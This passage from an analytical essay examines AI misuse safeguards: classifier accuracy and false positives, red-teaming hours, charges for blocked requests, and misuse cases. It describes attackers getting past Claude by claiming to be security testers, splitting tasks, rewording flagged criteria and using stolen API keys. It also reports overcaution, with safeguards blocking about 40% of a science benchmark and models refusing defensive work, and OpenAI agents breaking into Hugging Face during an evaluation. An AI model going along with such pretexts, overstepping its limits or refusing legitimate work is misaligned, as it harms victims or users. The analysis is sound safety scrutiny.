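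The 99% figure measures the new classifier against a technique someone devised for the old one. Like a fixed test set, it gives little information about what people would try next.

The reductions are also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not give the starting rates. If Fable did block almost every biology query at first, an 85% cut would leave about one in seven still going to a weaker model. Anthropic also describes the same figures in different ways. In August the 85% referred to all biology-related switches to a weaker model, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it refers to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. That announcement also describes the 60% as a fall both in false positives and in interventions, which include correct ones. Part of this fall comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which would reduce blocking even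 if the classifier were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

An outside test shows more clearly how the filters affect scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If blocked questions account for the whole drop, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the test.

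Switching a request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it. Like the less detailed answers considered earlier, it makes rewording less attractive, because someone who rewords a diverted request gains only the difference between the two models' answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 completed 17.6% of those the safeguards passed to it, although the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. But the gain from rewording is largest for requests that only the stronger model can help with, and these worry the company most.

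### Which layers judge content

In a post on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories by the task involved:

- **Prohibited use**, such as developing ransomware
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
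- **Benign use**, such as debugging

Anthropic writes that honest and harmful work in the high-risk category differ only in who does it and with what authorisation. But it intends Fable to block all such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy, so claiming authorisation in a prompt is not supposed to help. Security professionals and biologists can instead apply to verification programmes that give vetted people more permissive safeguards. This approach is close to the theory's recommendation to ignore reasons that anyone can invent and rely on a check outside the text.

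These categories describe how Anthropic intends the classifiers to behave. A classifier that processes the whole message may still react to its wording. Saebo and colleagues found signs of this in a different Claude model, Opus 5.5.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another safeguard, which prompts Claude after each response to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

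Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss counts as harmless. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, the system would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 999 others. That may be acceptable for choosing what to review, though not for blocking people automatically. Assessing a conversation afterwards gives the requester no refusal to learn from, but it happens too late to withhold the answer.

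Anthropic also launched Fable with one set of safeguards that was invisible to users, separate from those for cybersecurity and biology. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the company said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. This is the usual argument for secrecy in strategic classification. But Anthropic called its choice the wrong trade-off, apologised and made the safeguards visible within days of the launch.

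OpenAI also relies on several layers of safeguards. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's account of Astra's development describes refusal training, separate protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop an activity under way. OpenAI also restricts who can use the strongest cybersecurity functions. These restrictions depend on who is asking, while a monitor that follows a long task can respond to what the model does as well as to the user's initial request.

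Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra is substantially harder to talk out of its safeguards than its predecessor. The launch also included results from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags concerned misbehaviour by the model, not harmful intent by users.

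### What red-teaming says about manipulation cost

Companies pay people to try to defeat their safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming, and often publish the hours spent. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get the prototype to answer ten dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, or more than six at full detail.

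Testers, like Hardt's Contestant, stop when further effort is no longer worth the reward, so their 4,720 hours don't establish the minimum effort needed to manipulate the classifier. Someone who values her time at $100 an hour would spend at most 150 hours on a $15,000 prize, even if she were certain to win. A government agency might spend far more. The total also combines the work of many people, some of whom probably tried the same things. A malicious requester who needs only one answer has an easier task than the testers, who needed ten.

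The Fable launch illustrates the last point. Anthropic reports that government bodies, outside companies and its own staff tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a broadly effective way to bypass them. Yet the narrow method that worried the government became known within three days of release. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considers the method minor.

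Anthropic's draft scale for rating such methods is more informative than a count of hours. It scores how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can obtain it. This separates the effort of finding a method from the effort of using one someone else has found. A method that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores zero.

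Anthropic also sets part of the manipulation cost. Users who turn off automatic switching can edit a blocked message and try again. According to Anthropic's help pages, to disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifiers block. It does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage. According to a separate Anthropic page, the same rules apply to two less powerful models.

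At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent if the normal rate applies. A program that sent 100,000 variants of the request would cost its operator $1,000, while a person who tried five would pay five cents. Honest users also pay when their requests are wrongly blocked, though Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where such errors are rarest.

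### Spies who said they were defenders

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, run by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate alone.

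This is a real case of malicious requesters adopting the wording of an honest group, as the theory predicts when a claim takes no effort to make. Anthropic considers the false role the key to the deception, but the logs can't confirm this because they don't show whether Claude would have refused the same tasks without that role.

Splitting a task across several requests can also defeat a classifier that ignores the reasons users give, so Linder and colleagues recommend combining their ratings of individual requests with controls that track how requests add up.

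The attack's sustained activity eventually exposed the operators, with thousands of requests at peak and several operations per second. They could have worked more slowly, but speed and scale were much of what they gained by using AI, just as the spammer's message was meant to deliver the link to malware. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days and improved its cybersecurity classifiers.

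### How common is this?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and lone individuals were also running largely automated attacks like those of GTG-1002. In at least one case, a requester changed his wording after meeting resistance. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to score radio staff, partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, he gave them neutral names and kept the scoring.

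Other attackers disguised their identity rather than their intent. Several used stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to access Claude, so their requests seemed to come from the keys' legitimate owners. One political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Checks that don't rely on the prompt's text can therefore fail too, because verifying a customer doesn't establish who is using that customer's key.

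None of these records gives a rate. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Its larger dataset covers 832 accounts it banned for cybersecurity violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* notes that it includes only banned accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. Both collections probably overrepresent large operations, which leave more traces, and are unlikely to include someone who asked three well-disguised questions and left.

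The records show that capable groups sometimes pose as honest users. Anthropic goes further in its August post on biology, saying that sophisticated malicious actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, but it gives no count of such cases.

### What the companies can't see

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic partly credits the safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber operations on these models. That may be right, but Fable was generally available for only about two of the nine months covered, and attackers could use other models throughout. The report also can't include operations that nobody noticed.

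Some misuse goes unnoticed for a while. Zhang, Xia and colleagues write that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. These discoveries show that earlier layers let harmful work through, but they don't show how much remains undiscovered.

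People who give up leave even less evidence. A malicious requester who never sends his question because he expects a ban doesn't appear in any count. Honest people also give up. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face responded, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open models that it could run itself. In the original providers' logs, a switch like this might look like a few refusals followed by no further requests.

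To estimate what a classifier prevents, a company would have to compare similar requesters with and without it. Switching off a biological weapons filter at random would be reckless, but the company could randomly vary the width of its safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. A comparison of misuse before and after an update would give weaker evidence, because the model, its users and the company's detection methods may all change at once. The company could not determine requesters' true intent from either comparison.

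The companies also benefit when these figures look good. Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* while bringing back a product that a government order had forced it to suspend, so it had an incentive to describe the reported method as minor and its safeguards as strong. Anthropic cites government testers who agreed about the safeguards, but the public knows their view only through Anthropic. The 60% reduction comes from a product launch, where fewer interruptions are a selling point. Admissions that make a company look worse, such as the extra false positives in June and the successful intrusions by GTG-1002, deserve more trust. Outsiders can check how often a model refuses harmless requests by sending it some, as Saebo and colleagues did, but they have no comparable way to check how many attacks a company has stopped or missed.
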